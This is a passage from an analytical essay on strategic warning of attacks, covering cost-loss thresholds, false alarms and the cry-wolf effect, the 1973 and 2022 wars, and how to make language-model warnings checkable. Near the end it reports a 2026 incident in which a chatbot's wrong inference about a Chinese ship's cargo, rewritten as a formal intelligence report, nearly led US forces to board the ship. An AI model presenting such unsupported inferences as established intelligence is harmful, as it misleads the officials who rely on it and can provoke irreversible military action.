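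Acting on a strategic warning usually means departing from normal practice, so the result favours giving probabilities. But the loss in the game was 50% likely on average, and students who respond sensibly to 80% might still ignore 4%. The best warning would probably give each user the probability and state plainly that it has crossed the threshold that user set. This would also meet Grabo's requirement that recipients know they have been warned.

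Such a system has to report small probabilities without inflating them. A model instructed never to forecast below 5%, like the one described earlier, would produce warnings for the airline to avoid every border in the world all year.

### Must fewer misses mean more false alarms?

After a surprise attack, inquiries tend to ask why nobody warned, and the obvious remedy is to lower the threshold for warning. An agency that does this will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and each false alarm does some harm. This trade-off is the best-known argument against judging warning by the accuracy of forecasts alone. Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, argued against doing so without regard to the policy context in which people make and use forecasts. Accuracy doesn't show whether a miss or a false alarm is worse, so someone has to decide.

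The argument holds for any one ROC curve, because the detection and false-alarm rates rise together as the threshold falls, but it does not hold if discrimination improves. Swets and colleagues describe a study in which six general radiologists read 118 mammograms, first unaided and months later with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, they caught 67% of cancers unaided and 80% with the aids. With the aids, they could instead have kept catching 67% and cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8%. A threshold between these two would have improved both rates.

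Forecasters differ in the same way. Tetlock and colleagues drew illustrative curves for questions like those in the forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored. On these curves, at a hit rate of 50%, the false-alarm rate is 16% for superforecasters (people with a record of top accuracy in such tournaments) and 31% for ordinary forecasters.

Chan's critics and his defenders can therefore both be right. An agency that has to choose a threshold this week faces the trade-off, but with five years to improve its sources and methods it may escape part of it. Progress is likely to be harder in warning than in medicine, because an adversary, unlike a tumour, can deliberately disguise its preparations, as the Egyptian army did with months of rehearsals in 1973. The gains also have to be very large. Applied to the 2,597 quiet pair-weeks, the superforecasters' 16% would mean about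 416 false alarms a year and the ordinary forecasters' 31% about 805, and no government would act on either set of warnings.

### Can anyone put a price on a war?

The cost-loss rule needs a figure for the loss, but many people would refuse to measure lives, territory and the survival of a government in the same unit. The cost of the precaution can be just as hard to estimate, because calling up reservists may frighten the adversary into the attack it was meant to guard against.

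Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, show how much depends on these figures. Their model of the ten days before Pearl Harbor used the Japanese carriers' radio silence to update the probabilities of where the carriers were and where they were going. At the start, it gave a probability of about 86% that the target was Manila Bay and about 10% that it was Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies. The model recommended an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the probability of an attack there within seven days was too small to show on their graph. Even on 6 December, that probability was only 2.5%.

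The simple rule called for an alert on 2 December because Blum and Paté-Cornell set the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a surprise attack on Oahu, which implies a threshold of around 0.001%. If they had set it at a hundredth of the loss, the rule would not have called for an alert. They searched the records for how American leaders valued the two outcomes and found nothing usable, so the figures rest on "the authors' sense of history". They also assumed that an attack was certain to come eventually, so an alert could be premature but never false. The exercise shows that a tiny probability can justify a precaution, but it is poor evidence that Kimmel should have had his fleet on alert that day.

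This objection is serious, but it applies to every way of deciding. An official who wants to be 50% sure before moving troops is implicitly treating the move as half as costly as the loss it would avert. The rule needs only the ratio of loss to cost, and a rough estimate is often enough. If a government thinks the loss is between 50 and 200 times the cost, its threshold lies between 0.5% and 2%, so a forecast of 4% is high enough to justify acting. Graded responses also make the choice less stark, because a government can ask an embassy to check a report at a very low probability and wait for a much higher one before a call-up.

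### Can anyone estimate a probability of 0.1%?

Low thresholds are useful only if the probabilities near them are reliable. Superforecasters showed their skill in tournaments that asked about events experts had judged to be between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears.

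The main difficulty is getting enough feedback to tell which probability estimate is right. If the true probability of an attack is 0.1% per pair-week, a year's 2,600 pair-weeks will contain 2.6 attacks on average. If it is 0.2%, they will contain 5.2. Three attacks would be unsurprising in either case, so a year of results could not settle the question, although the airline's decision may depend on the answer.

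For this reason, the statistician Nassim Taleb and his co-authors dismissed such forecasting for extreme risks and favoured precaution where the whole system is in danger. Tetlock and colleagues replied that separating serious dangers from frivolous ones still requires a judgement of probability, even if nobody writes it down. They seem right, but that doesn't make very small probability estimates reliable. For warning, it is probably safer to trust a system's ranking of the 50 pairs, or a rise from 0.1% to 3%, than the difference between 0.1% and 0.2%.

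### Reporting the whole curve

An evaluation of a warning system should report the whole ROC curve instead of a single accuracy figure, so that each user can choose a threshold based on how much harm false alarms and missed events would do them. It should also state the base rate, how the evaluators chose the cases, and how many warnings a year each threshold would produce.

The left end of the curve, where false alarms are few, needs the closest attention. Most of the area under the curve comes from false-alarm rates that no government would tolerate, so a system can have the larger area and still be the worse one to use. If the superforecasters' curve keeps its assumed shape at the left end, its hit rate is only about 15% when the false-alarm rate is 2%. (Pairs of states may be easier to tell apart than tournament questions, since many are obviously quiet.)

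Three attacks are too few to draw a curve, because the hit rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Evaluators will need to pool several years or add more common events, such as border clashes and partial mobilisations. If they add these events, they will need to publish a separate curve for them, because a system that is good at foreseeing skirmishes may still miss wars.

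## False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

The cost-loss rule assumes that users respond as readily to the fifty-fourth warning of the year as to the first. They may not, because false alarms can make people less responsive to later warnings, which is called the cry-wolf effect. If this effect is large, each false alarm does harm beyond the cost of the precaution it prompts, and the threshold for warning should be higher than the rule implies.

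### What counts as a false alarm

Some warnings counted as false alarms are errors, as when an adversary that never meant to attack holds an exercise and an analyst mistakes it for a mobilisation. Others are right about the risk. If a forecaster gives each of ten possible attacks a 30% chance and seven never happen, those seven forecasts were not mistakes.

Whether a warning counts as a false alarm can depend heavily on luck. Five months before the October 1973 war, a memo from the US State Department's intelligence bureau called war by autumn a "better than even bet", according to the news agency JTA. The memo counts as a success because Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. If they had waited until the following spring, it would count as a false alarm, although its reasoning would have been just as good.

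A warning can also prevent the attack it predicts. If the government calls up its reserves, the adversary may see that it has lost surprise and call off the attack. The warning then counts as a false alarm, which makes a useful warning system look worse than it is. Suppose adversaries plan ten attacks, and the system warns of eight of them and issues 12 other warnings. If nobody acts on the warnings, all ten attacks go ahead, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm ratio is 60%. If governments act and deter four of the eight, only six attacks take place, four of them after a warning. The hit rate falls to 67% and the false-alarm ratio rises to 80%, although the warnings are the same and have prevented four attacks.

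Anyone who raises a false alarm can claim to have averted an attack. Timing offers a partial check. If the adversary stood down before it could have noticed the response to the warning, that response was not the reason. The best evidence is the adversary's own record of an order to attack and a reason for cancelling it. Such records may take decades to appear, and historians can still disagree about them.

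### Israel's alert of spring 1973

By 1973 Israel had heard several threats of war that came to nothing. President Sadat called 1971 "the Year of Decision" but did not attack. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes another scare, in which the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire along the Suez Canal at the end of that December. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, put the chance of an attempted crossing at "close to zero". Within weeks, Israel learned that Sadat had drawn back for the time being. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Israeli intelligence came to see Sadat as "a case of crying wolf".

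In April 1973 Ashraf Marwan, Israel's spy in Cairo, warned that war would begin in mid-May. Zeira disagreed again. INSS's *The Roots of the "Preconception" before the Yom Kippur War* (2024) quotes him telling the government on 24 April that the likelihood of Egypt opening fire in May was "very small". The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, still put the army on an alert known as Blue-White. They called up some reservists and moved a few units forward, and May passed without a war.

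American analysts were also unsure what the Arab military moves meant. The CIA's *Assessment of Indications of Hostilities Between the Arab States and Israel* (1973), dated 5 May, found little significance in any single move, but judged that together they could be preparation for war. It also considered them part of an effort to put psychological pressure on Israel and the United States. Twelve days later, a national estimate, *Possible Egyptian-Israeli Hostilities* (1973), judged that Sadat was making threats in the hope that Washington would press Israel, and that this could get out of control.

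The usual explanation in Israel for why no attack came is that Egypt and Syria were about to attack and the alert deterred them. Abraham Rabinovich, in the Times of Israel article *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country and career* (2025), writes that Sadat intended to attack in May but agreed to wait because President Assad of Syria needed a few months to absorb new Soviet weapons. In a third version, Moscow persuaded Sadat to hold off until after a US-Soviet summit in June, and Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, took credit for the delay. *We Will be Two Ismails*, a chapter from a history of Soviet involvement in the conflict, rejects Kissinger's version, citing evidence that Egypt and Syria had already settled on October.

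The historian Yoav Gelber disputes the premise. In *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), he uses the minutes of Israeli government and general staff meetings to argue that the leadership did not think war was imminent. He says the army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem and made its other preparations for the medium and long term. In his account, the leaders were worried because Libyan and Iraqi aircraft had reached Egypt in April. Their arrival met the Conception's condition for war, so Israel could no longer dismiss the possibility. The government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer.

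Deterrence looks like the weakest of these explanations. Rabinovich and Gelber disagree about whether Egypt meant to attack in May, but neither credits the alert with stopping an attack. The minutes Gelber uses are good evidence of what Israeli leaders thought but much weaker evidence of what Sadat intended, for which Gelber has to rely on Egyptian memoirs. Brookings' *Enigma*, former CIA analyst Bruce Riedel's account of the intelligence failure, adds that when the Egyptian exercise ended in May, the anti-aircraft missiles and much of the artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the canal. This is more consistent with Egypt postponing the war than abandoning it.

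If Assad's request caused the delay, Marwan was right about the plan in April, and Zeira was right about the outcome but for the wrong reason. Even if the two countries had chosen October all along, Marwan had warned of a real war but given the wrong month. His message failed as a tactical warning, but "false alarm" describes it poorly because, as a strategic warning, it gave Israel five months to prepare.

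### Did the alert make Israel slower in October?

There is better evidence that the alert changed whom Israel's leaders believed than for a common view, that Israel hesitated to pay for another alert because this one was expensive and seemed needless afterwards. Rabinovich writes that insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had kept his cool, and that Dayan and Elazar would not readily challenge him afterwards. On 3 October Zeira's deputy, Aryeh Shalev, told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Egyptian build-up was an exercise and reminded her that military intelligence had been right in May. According to Riedel, Meir shook his hand at the end of the meeting and thanked him for calming her down.

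The comparison with May should have worried her, because Syria now had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 six months before, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two in May. Before using an earlier false alarm as a guide, an analyst has to check that the new evidence resembles the old, and here it did not.

Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, explains the delay differently. He argues that about 36 hours before the attack, Israel's leaders stopped relying on the "low probability" estimate and began to assume that war might come, but still did not call up the reserves because they believed the regular army could hold the line without them. If he is right, disbelief cannot explain the last day and a half, though it could explain the days before, when a call-up would have helped most. The spring alert therefore probably contributed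 to the delay, mainly by raising the standing of the man who had opposed it, but it was one cause among several. Gelber's account weakens the argument from cost in particular, since a call-up for a parade would hardly have taught anyone that responding to warnings is wasteful.

### How much trust should a false alarm cost?

Some loss of trust after false alarms is reasonable, because a user who doesn't know how good a system is should learn from its record. The 50-pair system described earlier is right in 3.7% of its warnings. Even if it works as designed, there is a 47% chance (0.963^20) that its first 20 warnings will all be false.

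Suppose a user expects half the warnings to be right, about as firmly as if she had seen two right out of four. After 20 false alarms in a row, she has in effect seen two right out of 24, so she should expect about 8% of later warnings to be right. A second user has read that about 4% are right and believes it as firmly as if he had seen four right out of 100. After the same 20 false alarms, his expectation falls only to 4 in 120, or 3.3%.

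The first user will feel let down by the system and the second will hardly notice, but both should still act on the next warning if their threshold is 2%. A cry-wolf effect does harm when it makes people respond less than the system's record justifies. A test doesn't establish that harm if it finds only that people respond less after false alarms.

### Experiments on false alarms

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made the first systematic study of the effect, published in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. Signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. This shows that a cancelled threat can make the next one less frightening, but fear is only an indirect guide to action, since a defence official can order a call-up without feeling afraid.

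In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 354 University of Washington students decide, night after night, whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Each student saw a forecast of the overnight temperature and advice from a decision aid, and LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often that advice was a false alarm. More false alarms made participants less likely to follow the advice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers as calling this the first significant cry-wolf effect they knew of in a controlled experiment on weather decisions. The effect was moderate, and slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance.

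### Evidence from tornadoes and hurricanes

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies by area, so researchers can test whether more false alarms lead to more casualties. Simmons and Sutter did this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), comparing tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 while holding other factors constant. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. They also found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties about equally, which suggests that forecasters could not save lives simply by warning more readily.

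This is the strongest evidence that false alarms do harm, though it doesn't show what people did when a warning came. Researchers have asked people about that directly in surveys, with conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people took less protective action in counties with higher false-alarm ratios. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such relationship in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Residents who thought false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to say they would take shelter.

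In both surveys, people's beliefs about the local false-alarm ratio bore little relation to the true figure. This fits poorly with the simplest account of the cry-wolf effect, in which people keep track of false alarms and trust the next warning less. Repeated experience may change people's habits without their keeping track. Alternatively, places with many false alarms may differ in some way the statistical models missed, such as having storms that are harder to see coming.

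There is less evidence of a cry-wolf effect for hurricanes. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) studied South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 threatened the state but came ashore in North Carolina. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated for the second hurricane. They could see on television that the first storm was real and had narrowly missed them, so many may have regarded the warning as right about the risk. Residents have no such evidence of danger when a siren goes off by mistake, as has happened repeatedly in Carnation, a town in Washington State. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming.

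UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) concludes that high false-alarm ratios gradually make warnings less effective at prompting early action. That seems to fit the tornado casualties and the road-salting experiment, but it is too general for the hurricane evidence. The effect appears to be real, usually modest, and smaller when people can see why the warning was reasonable.

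### How far the weather findings apply to intelligence

Anyone who hears a tornado warning learns within the hour whether a tornado came, but a minister warned of war may not learn for decades whether an attack was planned, and may settle on whatever explanation suits him. Governments also receive far fewer serious warnings than Oklahoma residents do, so one memorable case can have a large influence. There are too few wars to repeat Simmons and Sutter's analysis on them.

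Governments also differ from the families who receive tornado warnings. Sheltering from a tornado takes up part of a family's evening, while calling up reservists can disrupt a whole economy, so a false alarm gives a government a stronger reason to doubt the next warning. But unlike most families, officials have staff who can examine why the last warning failed, which could make them less likely to dismiss the next one. The weather studies can't show which difference matters more.

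The biggest difference from weather warnings is that an adversary can produce false alarms on purpose. Oren points out that if Israel had mobilised in October 1973, Sadat could have called off the attack, ridiculed the Israelis as prone to panic and waited for another chance. An adversary that can easily make threats can thus force its opponent to choose between repeated expensive alerts and a growing habit of ignoring the signs. The size of the effect in weather is therefore probably a low estimate of what a determined government could achieve.

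### When alerts cost almost nothing

Unlike a human watch office, a language model can write any number of warnings. If the 50-pair system made its decisions daily instead of weekly and kept its false-alarm rate of 2%, it would issue about 365 false alarms a year instead of 52.

Many false alarms would be repeats. Suppose a model's estimate for one pair of countries varies at random between 3% and 5% from day to day, and the alert threshold is 4%. The system would issue and withdraw an alert every few days even if nothing changed on the border. Operators can prevent much of this by requiring a higher probability to start an alert than to keep it going. If an alert started at 4% and ended only below 2%, the same fluctuations would produce a single alert.

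Hospitals have long used automatic alerts. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians whose software showed them reminders about their patients. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. But acceptance of a newly introduced reminder did not decline over time, so the clinicians were not simply getting tired of alerts in general. Repetition seems to be the more important problem, and an AI system can easily create it by sending a new alert about the same troops every morning.

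People may also forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a colleague's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts before choosing whether to rely on it or on a human. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two results are compatible if users start with high expectations of a machine and lower them sharply after seeing it make mistakes. Neither study used language models, which can explain and defend their forecasts, so their users might be more forgiving or too easily persuaded.

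### Do the remedies work?

Graded probabilities have the best experimental support. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance with the advice and the quality of decisions. The probability helps users see that the advice was reasonable even if the night turns out warm, because a 30% chance of frost leaves a 70% chance of none. But the road-salting task involved fairly common events, so the doubt about very small probabilities remains. Probabilities also make poor warnings easier to excuse, since no single outcome can refute a forecast of 10%, so users also need the system's calibration record.

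Sending only the five most dangerous pairs each month, however high or low their probabilities, would protect users' time. But the system would then have to send five alerts in a quiet month, most of them about pairs unlikely to go to war, and leave out the sixth pair in a month when six were close to war. In effect, the threshold would fall when the world is calm and rise when it is dangerous, the reverse of what a user wants. A limit makes more sense for routine items that an analyst has time to check. Warnings above a user's own threshold for action should not count towards it.

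Explaining past false alarms should help, if the hurricane evidence is a guide, but people have to believe the explanation. UCI News describes a study of the mistaken missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018, when people waited 38 minutes for the all-clear. Anxiety in their Twitter posts rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes during the wait and persisted after officials announced the mistake. Some people did not know whether to believe the correction.

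A language model can also produce a plausible excuse for any failed warning, including the claim that the warning averted an attack. Operators should have the model record, when it issues a warning, what evidence would lead it to cancel that warning. If no attack comes, someone else should write the explanation and be free to conclude that the reason is unknown. In June 1973, an honest explanation would have been that no attack had come, nobody was sure why, and much of the Egyptian equipment was still beside the canal. Zeira's reputation would have benefited less from that explanation, but Israeli leaders would have been better prepared for the attack in October.

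### Measuring the response to a run of alerts

Evaluators should measure how users respond after a series of alerts, as well as whether the alerts were right. They could have experienced analysts keep a simulated watch for several weeks, randomly assigning each to see zero, five or twenty false alarms before the same well-founded warning. They would mainly measure how long each analyst takes to open that warning, whether she checks the evidence, and whether she recommends a precaution. Some groups should see alerts alone and others should see alerts with probabilities or explanations, to compare these remedies. Telling half the participants that the alerts come from a human team would show whether they judge a machine's errors more harshly.

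Evaluators should compare users' responses with what the stated probability justifies, given the known harm from acting needlessly and from failing to act, since ignoring a bad system is sensible. They should also check what users do when the system issues no alert. Someone who has learned to dismiss its alerts may still treat the absence of one as proof of safety, and would then be worse off than with no system. A test lasting a few weeks cannot reproduce years of false alarms, so operators should keep measuring after deployment, using logs of which alerts people opened, how quickly, and what they did next.

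## From warning to decision: belief, checking and action

A warning can reach an attentive reader and still fail because she doesn't believe it or responds badly. If the warning is false, acting on it may do more harm than ignoring it. A better forecasting model helps with only some of these problems, so its value depends on why warnings usually fail.

### Failures to warn and failures to respond

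In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Regan Copple uses a chain of four steps that the strategist Thomas Mahnken identified: whether an intelligence service observes the enemy's action, whether analysts interpret it correctly, whether decision-makers act, and whether their action helps.

Suppose each of the four steps goes right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then works 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. Replacing the analysts with a flawless model would raise this to 51%, which would still leave the country unprepared in about half of all cases. In practice the steps aren't independent, because leaders are more likely to act on a clear and well-supported interpretation, so better analysis may raise the success rate somewhat more than in this calculation.

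Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) makes the best-known argument that the later steps matter most. It argues that in the famous intelligence failures, decision-makers most often made the crucial mistake, analysts sometimes did, and the people who collected the information seldom did. Evidence about an adversary's intentions nearly always allows more than one reading, so leaders fall back on what they already believe, and busy leaders have little time to question those beliefs.

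Betts doubted that reorganisation could fix this, because each reform has its own drawbacks. Circulating secret reports more widely might have got the Honolulu request to Hawaii in 1941, but it would also have made Japan more likely to discover the codebreaking. Appointing an official devil's advocate soon becomes a ritual, and leaders learn to discount what he says. Planning for the worst case is expensive and can provoke the adversary. Betts concluded that reform can lower the rate of failure a little but never to zero, and that governments should therefore adopt policies that can survive a surprise.

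The clearest case for his view is the German invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Five days earlier, Soviet intelligence passed Stalin a report from a source in the German air ministry that preparations for the attack were complete. Stalin wrote an obscenity on it and called the source a disinformer. The Chinese offensive in Korea in November 1950 also supports his view, because the interagency committee had issued a substantial warning and nobody halted the UN advance.

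Israel's surprises in October 1973 and October 2023 fit less well, because the intelligence services themselves told the leadership that an attack was unlikely. Leaders who accept a wrong estimate from their own experts make a different mistake from those who ignore a right one. Nobody can tell from a handful of famous disasters which kind of failure is more common, because warnings that worked are studied far less. Betts's claim that failures are inevitable also leaves open how often they happen, and the rate matters, just as it matters to patients whether 1% or 10% of operations fail.

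### Precise intelligence and receptive leaders

Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) extends his work on foiled terrorist plots to include conventional wars. It argues that broad strategic warnings are fairly easy to obtain and often exist before major attacks, but that leaders rarely act on them and the warnings are too general to show what to do. In Dahl's account, preventing an attack takes precise intelligence about that attack and receptive leaders, who take the threat seriously and trust the intelligence.

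Two of his cases show the contrast. In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The US ambassador in Nairobi had repeatedly asked for a safer building, and the US government had general warnings about terrorism in the region but no precise intelligence on when or how the attack would come. In June 1993 the FBI arrested a group in New York while some of its members were mixing explosives for attacks on the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels. An informant inside the group had been recording its plans.

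Receptivity is difficult to measure fairly. If a historian infers that leaders were receptive from the fact that they acted, no case can disprove the theory. Dahl's definition partly avoids this, since records from before the attack may show what an official thought of the threat. A harder problem is that strategic warning may have its effect earlier, where it is difficult to see. A general warning can persuade a police force to recruit the informant who later supplies the precise intelligence, and the success is then credited to the informant rather than the warning.

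Still, search-enabled models mostly offer the kind of warning that Dahl found least effective. The obvious remedy is to add specific next steps to the warning. A model that puts the probability of an attack at 4% could add that the estimate would rise to about 30% if field hospitals near the border had received fresh blood, and name the towns where someone could look. This gives a receptive official an easy first step, and the check may produce the precise evidence that a sceptical official wants.

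### Ukraine, 2022

The Russian invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is a useful test of both arguments, because several governments had the same warning and responded differently. According to Copple, American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months ahead. Large Russian forces then moved towards the border from the central and western military districts. Copple dates the setting up of field hospitals to 19 February and treats it as the tactical warning, although a news story cited in the article's notes discussed a satellite photograph of one on 15 February.

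The American government tried to persuade others. It sent the director of the CIA, William Burns, to Moscow in early November 2021 to tell Russian officials what it knew, and in December it released an estimate that the invasion force could reach 175,000 troops. The French and German governments remained doubtful. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to cost Russia so much that it would choose another option. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin had made the same calculation, much as Israeli analysts had assumed in 1973 that Egypt still shared their view of what it needed for war.

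President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in Kyiv on 28 January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy. He told the *Washington Post* that August that a public warning would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month from the previous October, and that Russia would then have taken the country in three days. He said this after the event and had his own conduct to defend, but this is a cost-loss argument of the kind set out earlier, and it makes his public calm weak evidence of what he believed. Ukraine's armed forces also moved many of their aircraft and air-defence units shortly before the invasion, which they could do without alarming anyone.

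These cases partly support Betts. Kyiv had the warning but prepared less than it could have. In France, however, the mistake began in the intelligence services, so better analysis would have helped.

Leaders in Washington had detailed intelligence and believed it, which met both of Dahl's conditions, but Russia still invaded Ukraine. President Biden had ruled out sending troops to fight, and the threat of sanctions did not deter Putin. Dahl's conditions may be necessary for preventing an attack, but someone must also be able and willing to stop it. The warning still helped. Britain flew anti-tank weapons to Ukraine in January, and the allies had agreed on much of their response before the invasion began. If the purpose of warning is to limit damage, as Davis argued, this warning succeeded.

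The episode also shows why recipients need to see the evidence. Many European officials remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. They could not inspect all the secret sources behind the new warnings, so they had to decide how far to trust Washington. But anyone could examine the commercial satellite photographs. A model that works from public sources has an advantage here, because it can show an ally or a sceptical minister everything it used. Being right about the invasion also did not guarantee being right about its course, as American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days.

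### Acting before certainty

Some leaders accept that a warning may be right but wait for one that leaves no doubt. Copple describes a growing belief among US officials below the most senior ranks that an unmistakable warning will always come in time for final preparations. Plans that depend on this belief can fail even when there is plenty of evidence.

Israel had such a plan in 1973. It expected visible Egyptian preparations to give it 48 hours' notice, enough to call up its reserves and get them to the front. Egyptian doctrine, which followed Soviet doctrine, called for starting a war by bombing the enemy's air force, so Israeli intelligence watched Egypt's airfields. The plan therefore depended on a sign that Egypt could choose not to give, and Egypt had dropped the bombing from its plan after judging that it would lose too many aircraft. Israel began a partial call-up only on the morning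 of 6 October, at least two days later than it had planned.

Copple recommends building military plans on ambiguous warning, such as an adversary's posture and readiness to start a war. This seems right for precautions that are cheap or easy to reverse. The case for expensive precautions is weaker, because both of the article's main examples, Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war, ended in an attack. A fair test would include build-ups that did not lead to an attack, such as the Soviet preparations against Poland in 1980, and count what early action would have cost in those cases.

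### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026 the US military nearly made the opposite mistake. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, but stopped when officials looked into the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

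CNN's sources are all anonymous, and not all of them support every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage in which CNN attributes each claim.

| Claim | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four people familiar with the episode |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
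| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the error arose after an analyst at Special Operations Command queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts to infer what the ship was carrying. The analyst then had AI rewrite the result in the standard format of a military intelligence report, which apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence.

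CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately comment. These accounts all rely on CNN's report, so together they are no stronger than that report alone. The outline seems credible because four sources support it. The claim that the episode almost started a war is one person's judgement, and a boarding might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic crisis.

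Such errors are easy to make. Many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses, so a manifest that lists vacuum pumps supports the claim that the cargo could serve a weapons programme. If one summary drops the "could" and a second leaves out the pumps, the reader sees only a shipment of nuclear components. It is not known whether this happened in the case of the Chinese ship.

The chatbot's error reached the military even though it passed through a human analyst. Defense One (2026) reports research at Wharton business school, which found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A rule that a human must approve every warning therefore offers little protection unless that person has the means and time to check it.

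The lesson of the ship is compatible with Copple's advice to act on ambiguous warning, because the two cases involve different kinds of doubt. In October 1973 Israel could not have removed its doubt about Sadat's intentions by waiting another day. Officials resolved the doubt about the ship's cargo by checking existing documents. A government can sensibly act while it is unsure what an adversary will do, but it has much less excuse for acting before anyone has read the source.

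A commander can send up aircraft while others are still checking the report, because the aircraft can be called back. Boarding another country's ship can't be undone, so the check has to be finished first. In this case the check was finished in time, but only just before the planned operation.

### What makes a machine-written warning checkable

US intelligence agencies already have common rules for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. It dates from 2007, after the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, and the Director of National Intelligence revised it in 2015. Four of its nine "tradecraft" standards bear directly on checking. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain how uncertain they are, separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements,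 and analyse alternatives.

Under these rules, an invented version of the ship report would look something like this. The manifest lists twelve vacuum pumps, and the report links to the page. An intercepted message mentions a delivery to a named company, and the report gives the message's date and original wording. The model *infers* from these two facts that the pumps are for a weapons programme. The main alternative is that a food-processing plant ordered them, and a specialist could settle which is right by looking up the pumps' model number. A reader can quickly see that the weapons claim is the one to doubt and that a specialist could check it.

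The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of the event, and confidence is the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that probability. Analysts must not put both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst can be highly confident that the chance of an attack is only 10%, although Copple associates high confidence with unambiguous warning. For a model, a practical measure of confidence is how far the estimate would move if one source turned out to be wrong. If the whole conclusion depends on a single intercept, the reader should check that intercept first.

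The directive assigns fixed verbal terms to ranges of probability, which suits strategic warning badly. The lowest range, from 1% to 5%, is "almost no chance" or "remote", so the 4% forecast that justified rerouting an airline's flights would reach the airline as "almost no chance". A warning system should give the number, with the usual level for comparison, such as "4%, up from 0.1% in a normal week".

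It is hard to score a report reliably against the directive. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 trained raters grade 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems, using a rubric based on the directive's standards. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another, but group averages were reliable, and the paper recommends at least three raters per report. A high grade also doesn't show that a report is true. A language model can easily add a confidence level and a paragraph on alternatives to a false claim and make it look more careful than it is.

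Links to sources are easier to test. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, asked people to check the answers of four search engines that used language models. Only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those systems are several generations old, and current ones are presumably better. But answers that readers found more fluent and useful also tended to have worse citations, and that finding may prove more lasting. Readers of the ship report could likewise have taken its polished format as a sign of reliable sourcing.

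A link shows only that the source contains the claim. The source may have copied the claim or been planted to mislead, so the reader also needs to know where the claim came from.

### How often models guess

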